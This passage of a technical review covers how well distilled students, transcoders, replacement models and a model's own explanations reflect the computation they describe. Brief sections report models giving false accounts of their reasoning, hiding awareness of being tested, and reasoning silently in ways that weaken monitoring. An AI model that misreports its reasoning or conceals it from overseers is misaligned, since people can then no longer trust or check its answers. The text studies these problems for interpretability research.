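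Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. When they trained the small model on those effects, its estimates correlated with them at more than 0.9. With a realistic predictor, the correlation was about 0.72, higher than the predictor's own 0.65. They attribute the improvement to smoothing out some of the predictor's errors. The small model was therefore closer to the truth partly because it differed from the predictor, so it would be a misleading account of the predictor's estimates.

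The smoothing did more harm in unusual cases. The predictor advised 34 of the 1,834 pupils against the course, but the small model recommended it to all 34. Its recommendations still matched the predictor's for 98.1% of pupils, the same rate as recommending the course to everyone.

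## Students that match the teacher on familiar data and diverge elsewhere

An agreement rate, such as the 98.1% for Pan and colleagues' small model, is an average over the inputs someone chose to test. It can hide failures on rare inputs, and it doesn't cover kinds of input the test left out.

### Two measures of agreement

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, used two measures of how closely a student copies its teacher. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same label first. Predictive KL divergence compares all the probabilities that the models assign:

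$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_j p_t(j)\,\ln\frac{p_t(j)}{p_s(j)}$$

Here $p_t(j)$ and $p_s(j)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for label $j$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and the reported figure is its average over test inputs.

Top-label agreement and divergence can rank students differently. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 40%. A student that gives them 90% and 10% has the same top label as the teacher but a divergence of 0.31. A student that gives them 49% and 51% has a different top label, although its divergence is only 0.02.

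Agreement also rises with accuracy, even between unrelated models. If one model is right 75% of the time and another 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled a control student in the same way from a different teacher. A student shows evidence of copying its teacher only if it agrees with that teacher more than the control does.

### Identical networks that fail to copy

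For their easy case, they trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on only 200 images of digits so that it would make mistakes. They then distilled it into a new network of the same design, using the MNIST digits and up to about 700,000 more images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test digits.

They repeated this with ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's design, so it could have matched the teacher exactly by learning the same weights. But the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test photographs, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation data.

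One possible cause is that the data do not contain enough information to single out the teacher. To test this, Stanton and colleagues distilled a teacher that averaged five ResNet-56 networks, using data enriched in several ways. Agreement was 84.5% with ordinary flips and crops of the training photographs and 86% with the best alternative, which blended pairs of photographs. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures lowered agreement. With photographs the teacher had not seen in training, agreement never rose much above 85%. The control students often did nearly as well.

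The other possible cause is that the student fails to match its teacher even on the data used to train it. Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on the distillation images. A ResNet-56 student matched its teacher on 95% of the 50,000 synthetic images, but agreement fell to 60% when the researchers combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes.

A smaller experiment isolated this failure. The researchers trained a ResNet-20 student to match a teacher with the same architecture, so a perfect match was possible. Starting from random weights, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student at a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still settled on a poor match when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement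 rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimisation is a key reason for the poor match. They also describe a trade-off in which more varied images better identify the teacher's function but are harder for the student to fit. Their students are as opaque as the teachers, so these percentages do not apply to students that are decision trees or sums of curves.

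### When a worse copy is a better model

A student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it, as Suh and Jha's best student did on the heart disease data. In one of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, the teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and the student on 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. With two labels, exactly one model is right wherever they disagree, so the student alone was right on about 7.3% of reviews and the teacher alone on about 6.3%. Copying the teacher more closely would have removed the student's corrections along with its new mistakes.

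Copying helps a student more when the teacher is much better than the student would be on its own. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with a single ResNet-56 as teacher, adding synthetic images raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher combined three networks, adding the images raised both.

The amount of data matters for the same reason. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only part of the data that their teachers had used. With 10% of CIFAR-100, a student trained on the true labels was 35.4% accurate, and distillation added 25.5 percentage points. With all the data, distillation added 2.1 points. The gain in accuracy rose with the gain in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion to say that most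 of the benefit accompanies closer agreement, but a perfect match is unnecessary. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because any student that becomes more accurate will agree more often with an accurate teacher.

Distilled language models are also imperfect copies of their teachers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models into smaller ones with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's agreement with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on simple arithmetic problems from 73.7% to 84.7%. On GSM8K, a set of harder school problems, the distilled student gave the teacher's answer only 35% of the time.

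Ramesh and colleagues report that agreement with the teacher correlates negatively with student performance on some tasks, and suggest that effective students depart from their teachers. But they also report a negative correlation between performance and model size, even though their larger students were more accurate, so "performance" here probably means improvement through distillation. The negative correlation with agreement may arise only because small students have the most room to improve and, since they make more mistakes, also disagree more with an accurate teacher.

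### Simplified models of nested brackets

A simplified model can also match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets. After "([{}", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open.

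The training data were 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten places from their partners, and they used three kinds of test:

| Test strings | What is new | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Bracket types, in a familiar pattern of opening and closing | Perfect |
| Unseen structures | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
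| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than ten | About 75% |

The first of the networks' two layers estimates how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses attention to find the bracket that needs closing. At each position, the second layer computes a list of numbers called a query, compares it with a similar list called a key for each earlier position, and gives the most weight to the best matches. The best match is usually the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

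Friedman and colleagues simplified only this second step, in three ways. Dimension reduction kept only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings. Clustering replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. One-hot attention gave all the weight to the best match and required no fitting to data.

Keeping four of the 32 dimensions preserved nearly 100% of the predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, the four-dimensional version often made different predictions from the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. Someone who studied either simplified model would have wrongly expected the original to fail on unseen structures.

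The fitted versions kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lost some of the finer detail. This loss can go unnoticed. For example, a rule might predict the next closing bracket by finding the latest opening bracket whose depth has the same parity as the current depth. After "([{}", the current depth is two and the latest opening bracket at an even depth is "[", so the rule correctly predicts "]". After "([{<>}", the depth is again two, but the latest opening bracket at an even depth is "<", which has already been closed, so the rule wrongly predicts ">". A test made up only of strings like the first would not reveal this error.

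One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well on familiar depths and new structures, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but still spread too much over others. For example, if it gave "[" a weight of 0.4 and two earlier "(" brackets 0.3 each, the round brackets would total 0.6, which could tip the prediction to ")". One-hot attention keeps only the "[" and gets the answer right. As an explanation, it therefore overstates how well the original handles deep nesting.

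### The same gap in computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head (a separate attention calculation within a layer) at a time by reducing its dimensions, then counted how often the prediction stayed the same among characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models matched the original more often on Java than on the unfamiliar languages. Within Java, deeper nesting made no visible difference, perhaps because other features of human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

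The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function, such as the name of a variable. Simplifying one attention head to 16 of its 64 dimensions preserved 75% of these predictions on Java and as few as 61% on an unfamiliar language. That head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help copy what came after it. Copying a name requires attention to one exact place, whereas many nearby clues can help predict a space or a common keyword.

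The simplified model may diverge partly because of the data used to build it, since a direction that hardly varies in the training strings may matter for more deeply nested ones. But Friedman and colleagues warn that adding unusual strings might not be enough, because a feature can be important to the computation and still account for little of the variation. The same concern applies to replacement models, which are more readable networks that stand in for parts of a language model's computation.

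### How one feature can take another's place

Fitting constrains a student only where there are data. Suppose a teacher computes $f = 2x_1$, and the data include a second feature, $x_2$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. For any number $c$, consider the student

$$g = (2 - c)\,x_1 + c\,x_2$$

The difference $g - f$ is $c(x_2 - x_1)$, so the average squared gap between the two models is $2c^2(1-\rho)$. If $\rho = 1$, as with income and postcode, the gap is zero for every $c$.

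Even when the two features are imperfectly correlated, a student that uses the wrong one can closely match the teacher. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $c = 2$, the student uses only $x_2$, the wrong feature, and its gap is 0.08, or 2% of the teacher's output variance of 4. If the two features later become unrelated, the gap rises to 8, while a student that always answered 0 would have a gap of 4.

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, produced such a swap in image networks. Their students had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird by imitating teachers already trained on ImageNet. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the distillation images, always 0 for spoonbills, 1 for flamingos and so on. In the test images, the digits were random. The teachers had learned without the digits and stayed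 more than 97% accurate. The students' accuracy was as follows, where guessing would give 20%:

| Teacher and student | Outputs only, no digits | Outputs only, digits on half the images | Outputs only, digits on all | SubDistill, digits on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101 to MBNetv4 | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| ViTB16 to EffFormerv2 | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

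The researchers also replaced one patch of each image at a time and compared the effects on teacher and student. The students that had matched only the teacher's outputs depended mainly on the corner with the digit. In the worst cases, the patches that mattered more to the teacher tended to matter less to the student. Anyone who used such a student to explain the teacher would wrongly conclude that the teacher relies on the digits rather than the birds.

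SubDistill, the most robust method, also trains the student's inner layers to reproduce the parts of the teacher's internal activity that matter for the task. Chormai and colleagues chose the settings for all the methods using images with random digits, which gave every method some help. A developer who didn't suspect the digits would not have such images.

### Do students inherit the teacher's reasons?

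The digit experiment shows that students can fail to learn the features their teachers use to make predictions, but not how often this happens. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues propose a testable definition of knowledge transfer, which requires student and teacher to give the same outputs when someone deliberately changes the features behind an input. They joined a photograph to a picture of clothing and added a box of random pixels whose position could also reveal the label. Students trained to match only the teacher's outputs tended to rely on the box, the simplest cue. They could also learn to use the clothing when it appeared only in the distillation data, so a student may rely on features that its teacher never used. Training students to match the teacher's gradients or internal representations as well reduced these problems in some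 cases but not all.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* reports more inheritance, finding that distillation can indirectly lead students to locate objects as their teachers do, ignore the same changes to an image and make mistakes on the same adversarial images.

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the internal components that the 12-layer GPT-2 and its six-layer distilled version, DistilGPT-2, use to continue a sequence of numbers. The student relied more heavily on fewer components, combined some of the teacher's functions and dropped others, such as one head's detection of repeated elements. The researchers found similar reorganisation in a BERT teacher and student and in a Llama teacher and student.

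*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 with its distilled student, DistilGPT-2, on two tasks whose internal mechanisms earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2. In one, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. No attention head in DistilGPT-2 took over the role of the heads that pick out the name in GPT-2.

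In the other task, the model must complete a date range with a later year. The student kept 87.7% of the teacher's performance, and one of its heads in layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern as a head in the teacher's layer 9. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student moving the mechanism to an earlier layer. But DistilGPT-2's layers started as copies of alternate GPT-2 layers, and the two heads have the same number within their layers, so the student may have kept a head it started with.

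Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that aggregate measures miss such losses. General measures of text prediction did show the student doing about 50% worse, but they don't reveal which mechanism failed. Testing the task with names shows the failure in the student's outputs, so this is not a case of two models giving the same answers for different reasons.

Researchers can also compare the steps that a student and its teacher write or take before their final answers. Ramesh and colleagues measured how much the wording of the student's written working overlapped with the teacher's. For the smallest Qwen student, distillation raised this overlap score on GSM8K from 47.3 to 51.4 out of 100. One student scored highly because it wrote nearly the same steps as its teacher, although it calculated 28 × 4 as 56. Another reached the right answer by entirely different steps.

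*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compares which sentences of a written solution receive the most attention inside the teacher and the student. Distillation raised all four agreement scores by 0.04 to 0.08. One score was already 0.70 before distillation, so a reader who saw only the final score could credit distillation with similarity the models already had. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a coding model distilled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all the same kinds of action as its teacher, but its attempts at programming tasks shared only about a fifth of the teacher's patterns of tool use (20.4% when they succeeded and 19.3% when they failed).

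### A stronger test of a student

Anyone who uses a student to explain its teacher should measure their agreement on several kinds of input, including rare and unfamiliar ones, and report each result separately. They should also break correlations on purpose, as Chormai and colleagues did with random digits, and include a control student trained to imitate a different teacher.

The most direct test changes the same feature in both models' inputs and compares the responses. For a teacher $f$, a student $g$ and a change $I$, one can measure

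$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\,[f(x) - f(x - I)] - [g(x) - g(x - I)]\,\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

This test adapts the infidelity score of Yeh and colleagues by replacing the attribution's predicted change in output with the student's change. For a teacher $2x_1$ and a student $2x_2$, lowering $x_1$ alone by 1 lowers the teacher's output by 2 and leaves the student's unchanged, a squared gap of 4. The test exposes this difference even though the two models may agree almost perfectly on the original data. As with the infidelity score, the result depends on the choice of input changes and reveals nothing about the models' internal steps.

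Similar inputs can also improve training. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) adds inputs close to where the teacher's answer changes, which pulls the student's decision boundary towards the teacher's. But if the added inputs have to resemble the original data, they may preserve the correlation that causes the problem.

Another approach is to train the student on the teacher's internal activity. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) aligns selected components of the student with those that perform the task in the teacher, and reports that mechanisms can transfer this way. *OPMD* (2026) notes that matching outputs does not determine the student's internal computation. It converts the teacher's internal states into a form the student can use, then trains the student to reproduce them on text the student has written. Both methods need access to the teacher's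 internals, which outsiders did not have with COMPAS. Their students are also ordinary language models, so a student that inherited every mechanism would still need explaining.

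## Language models: replacement models and the model's own account

A language model can explain its decisions in words, without an attribution method or a student model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such explanation with the computation that produced the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95, and when they asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but they found a different procedure inside the model.

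A language model's explanation of its own answer is post-hoc even though the same network wrote both. The network generates the explanation after the answer, in a separate computation that need not resemble the one that produced the answer.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model's activity in terms of internal features, units that become active for a recognisable concept and are inactive most of the time. These are different from the input features of earlier sections. Addition suits this approach because researchers can run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each internal feature is active.

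For 36 + 59, the model estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit in parallel. On the size path, an internal feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for "the sum is near 92". On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, activating another for "the sum ends in 5". The two paths combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

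In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this account by changing the original model's activity while it ran. They set each internal feature in a chosen group to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for the two numbers' last digits shut down the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes had the opposite effect.

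When they suppressed only the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The labels are also only approximate, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, not 98. A third path, of medium precision, may account for the difference.

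### Why the model's account is false

The model's reply is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but it also describes a step that does not appear in the traced computation. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, whereas the model estimates the size of the sum from the two whole numbers without using that carry. A looser reply, such as "I combined the digits", would only have left out detail.

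The answer of 98 cannot distinguish the two procedures, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1, so column addition would give 98. Another intervention is more informative. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the table entry for 6 and 9, the model's predictions spread over a range of about five. Someone doing column addition who lost the sum of the ones would know only that the tens digit was 8, or 9 with a carry, so the answer could be anywhere from 80 to 99. The model still had a more precise estimate of the sum, and column addition never computes such an estimate.

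The model was asked how it got the answer, and its reply was false. One could still defend the reply as a justification of the answer, since column addition does show that 95 is correct. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the conversation in which the model gave its account, and for the answer 95 they found the same internal features as when the model was given the sum alone.

They suggest the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. The reply is plausible because it resembles those explanations, regardless of how the model adds.

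Both procedures give the same sums, so all the evidence against the reply comes from the model's internals and depends on the tool the researchers used to examine them.

### Distilling a model one layer at a time

A language model's individual units tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a more interpretable network to replace part of the model. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention step, which moves information between words, and a block called an MLP, which processes information at each word. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, with only a few of its internal features active at a time.

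The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which an internal feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the state that layer $\ell$ reads and $\hat y^\ell$ is the transcoder's imitation of that layer's MLP output, then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\bigr), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

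The list $a^\ell$ holds the activity of the internal features at layer $\ell$, the $W$ matrices hold the learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that grows with the number of active features.

A cross-layer transcoder distills the model's internal steps. It has to match every MLP's output, which rules out many wrong imitations. But it still matches only outputs within each step, so the postcode problem can recur there.

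The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, about 235 of which were active for a typical token (a word or word fragment). Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

### From half the predictions to all of them

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. The replacement's most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. The researchers made the test harder by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors also accumulate, because each layer receives the imperfect output of the layers before it.

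Other tests give much higher figures. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the model's top prediction 98.7% of the time. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of a particular memory task, so the two percentages are not comparable.

A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. At each layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also copy the attention patterns and certain scaling factors from the original model's run on that prompt and hold them fixed. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly.

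This perfect match is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error terms guarantee it. Suppose that part of an MLP computes $x^2$ and the transcoder has learned $2x$. On a prompt where $x = 3$, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so an error term of 3 is added to make 9. If a researcher raises $x$ to 4, the error term stays at 3, and the local replacement gives $8 + 3 = 11$ while the original gives 16. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

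If researchers hold attention fixed, the effects of the internal features on one another simply add up. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributes to the next ones and to the output. But the graph does not show why the model attended to some words and not others. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to an internal feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

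The error terms can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to understand. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in deliberately garbled spelling, and the model refused. At the garbled words, the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had prompted the refusal.

### Testing the account on the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and interventions test it. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal features for Texas in the original model and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

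*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation derived from a transcoder explains the substitute first of all, and that matching outputs cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. The paper adds that the swap is stronger evidence because researchers change features in the transcoder but measure the effect on the original model's output.

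Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict such effects in general. They removed one internal feature from the original model and measured the effect on another. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The gap grew quickly over later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects.

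Larger transcoders matched the original model's outputs more often, but in the test with matched changes they did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and much worse on their size. Output agreement alone would have suggested that the larger transcoders were more faithful.

The interventions also have weaknesses as tests. Up to the layer where an intervention ends, its direct effects on other internal features agree with the graph by design. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which is why the spread of about five in the addition case matters more than the survival of the size estimate. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, although they fixed their labels and groupings before seeing the results. They say that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,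 and that their published cases are successes.

The addition account is stronger than most because, as Ameisen and colleagues note, other researchers had already found without transcoders that language models add by combining parallel rules about size and remainders. Showing that the model doesn't carry is harder than showing that it uses the two paths, because the error terms could hide a weak carrying mechanism.

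### Mechanisms that exist only in the replacement

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists proxy fidelity as an open problem. A readable stand-in that matches the original model's outputs may still contain internal features and circuits (groups of connected features) that the original lacks, or miss some that it has.

The design of cross-layer transcoders encourages one such error. Suppose a model gets from Dallas to Texas in one layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. A cross-layer transcoder could use a single feature that recognises Dallas and writes "Texas" into the first layer's output and "Austin" into the later layer's. It would reproduce both outputs with one active feature instead of two, and so incur a smaller penalty. The graph would then show a direct step from Dallas to Austin. Replacing Texas with California between the two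 layers would expose the error, because the original model would switch to Sacramento while the transcoder would still write "Austin".

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph showed the intermediate step for Dallas, but Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of this error in another prompt. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain, so its graph did not show the exchange. If the exchange also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

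Barez and colleagues worry most about claims that something is absent, because the original model may have a deception circuit even if researchers find none in the replacement. They recommend that researchers state how much of the computation they searched, for example that "no deception circuit was found" among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of declaring that none exists. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* makes the kind of inference they warn about. Certain circuits did not appear in the smallest model, and the paper treats the 98.7% match as proof that a poor replacement was not the reason. A high match makes that reason less likely but cannot rule it out.

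They also note that published fidelity figures come mainly from small models and short texts, and that fidelity is lower for arithmetic and complex reasoning than for factual recall. Since transcoders tend to do worse on arithmetic, the interventions on the original model are more important in the addition case.

One remedy they propose is the interchange intervention, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one input into its run on another and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. This would be a sharp test of the model's claim to have carried the 1. For example, the last-digit activity from 36 + 59 could be copied into the run on 22 + 41 = 63, which involves no carry. If the model uses parallel paths, it should combine "ends in 5" with "near 63" and answer 65. If it uses column addition, the 15 from 6 + 9 should also carry a 1 into the tens, giving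 75.

Developers can build the same kind of test into training by rewarding a replacement for responding to swaps as the original does. Barez and colleagues also call for a mathematical limit on how far two networks' computations can differ when their outputs match to a given degree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes another option, Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder when its slopes differ from the original's. In the $x^2$ example, the slope at $x = 3$ is 6, so the transcoder would have to learn something like $6x - 9$. At $x = 4$ this gives 15, much closer to the true 16 than the earlier 11.

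### Do models mention what influenced them?

Looking inside a model takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders for a nine-billion-parameter model takes about 3,844 hours on a high-end chip. Changing the input and seeing whether the model's explanation mentions the change is a way to check the explanation with less computation.

Suppose a model chooses option C on an exam question, but chooses B when the prompt adds that a professor favours B. If the model's explanation discusses only the subject matter, it leaves out something that affected the answer. Since language models can give different answers to the same prompt, the comparison needs many repetitions. If the model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint and 70% with it, and the hint never pushes it away from B, then the hint accounts for 50 of every 70 B answers given with the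 hint, or about 71%. Faithful explanations of the other 20 would not have to cite the hint.

Even if a model mentions the hint, the rest of its explanation may be false. The test also cannot detect when a model misdescribes its steps, such as by saying it carried the 1.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude a hard math problem with a wrong hint, and Claude produced a convincing series of steps leading to the wrong result. A reader who saw only the steps would think they showed how Claude reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that written reasoning often misrepresents what a model does internally, so doctors who use a model for diagnosis may be unable to rely on it.

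Unlike an explanation written afterwards, reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, because the model can read and use the earlier text. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written out the column addition first, the carried 1 could have contributed to the answer. But it had to answer in one word, so it did all the work internally.

Models may now be doing more of their reasoning without writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve a problem without written steps has less need for the steps it does write, so those steps are weaker evidence of how it reached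 its answer.

However, in October 2025 Anthropic announced in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that its researchers had found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. Barez and colleagues describe research that tests whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning that it can report on them better than an outsider could, and that trains models to give such reports. These results don't conflict with the addition case, because a model could report accurately that it is processing a certain concept and still be wrong about how it adds.

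### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can also train a copy of a model to describe the original's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model. The first receives an activation (the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point) and describes it in ordinary language. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals.

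The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. They revealed, for example, a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when its output did not mention this. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

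They acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "violin" meant suspicion of being tested, and the reconstruction would still be accurate. Starting from copies of an ordinary language model makes such a code less likely but does not rule it out.

A correct description also shows only that the information is present in the model's state. The state might encode a user's occupation even if the model doesn't use it in the answer. Giving the occupation as the reason would then repeat the mistake in the conditional SHAP explanation involving BMI. Showing that the model used the occupation would require changing that part of the activation and checking whether the answer changed.

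*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers readouts that are easier to check. Feng's system takes a direction in the model's internal state, which may correspond to a concept, and writes example texts that should strongly activate it. Anyone can test whether they do by running them through the original model. A version built on Qwen3.6-27B produced texts that activated 89% of the internal features set aside for testing. It also reproduced held-out activations better than a natural language autoencoder did.

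The check confirms that a text activates the direction, but people still have to work out what the texts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues found this hard even for arithmetic. From example texts alone, they at first thought an internal feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a 6 and a 9. They discovered the mistake only because they could test the feature on every two-digit sum, and such a complete test is impossible for a concept such as deception.

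Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) refined a method that lists the individual concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The new version filters out noisy signals, so it more reliably finds the intermediate results the model uses in its reasoning.

It is less clear how much these tools help people or automated systems investigate a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with their autoencoders did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which a related tool, the activation oracle, gave AI agents no clear advantage over testing the model's behaviour.

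Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down. He says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's internal activations.

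## Models trained to support their own explanations

Researchers use transcoders and autoencoders to explain networks that were not trained to be readable. The main alternative is to train a model to support explanations from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For any passage it generates, users can see which words of the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed and which training texts are similar.

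The researchers work for Guide Labs, a start-up that had raised $9 million in seed funding by December 2025 (Chowdhry, 2025, *Guide Labs*). *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announces a chatbot platform built on the model and invites companies to become partners. Guide Labs therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. But Julius Adebayo, who supervised the project, also led the studies of scrambled networks and hospital tags, so his doubts about post-hoc methods predate the product.

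### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters the input or the model's internal state.
- **Validity:** the model's training included alterations of that kind.

Agreement is similar to a low infidelity score, but it limits each error instead of averaging the errors. It also depends on which alterations one tests.

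For a model to count as inherently interpretable, the variables named in the explanation must also be used to compute the output, be described accurately, and together account for at least a set share of the prediction. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand every part of such a model.

### Why it helps to train on missing words

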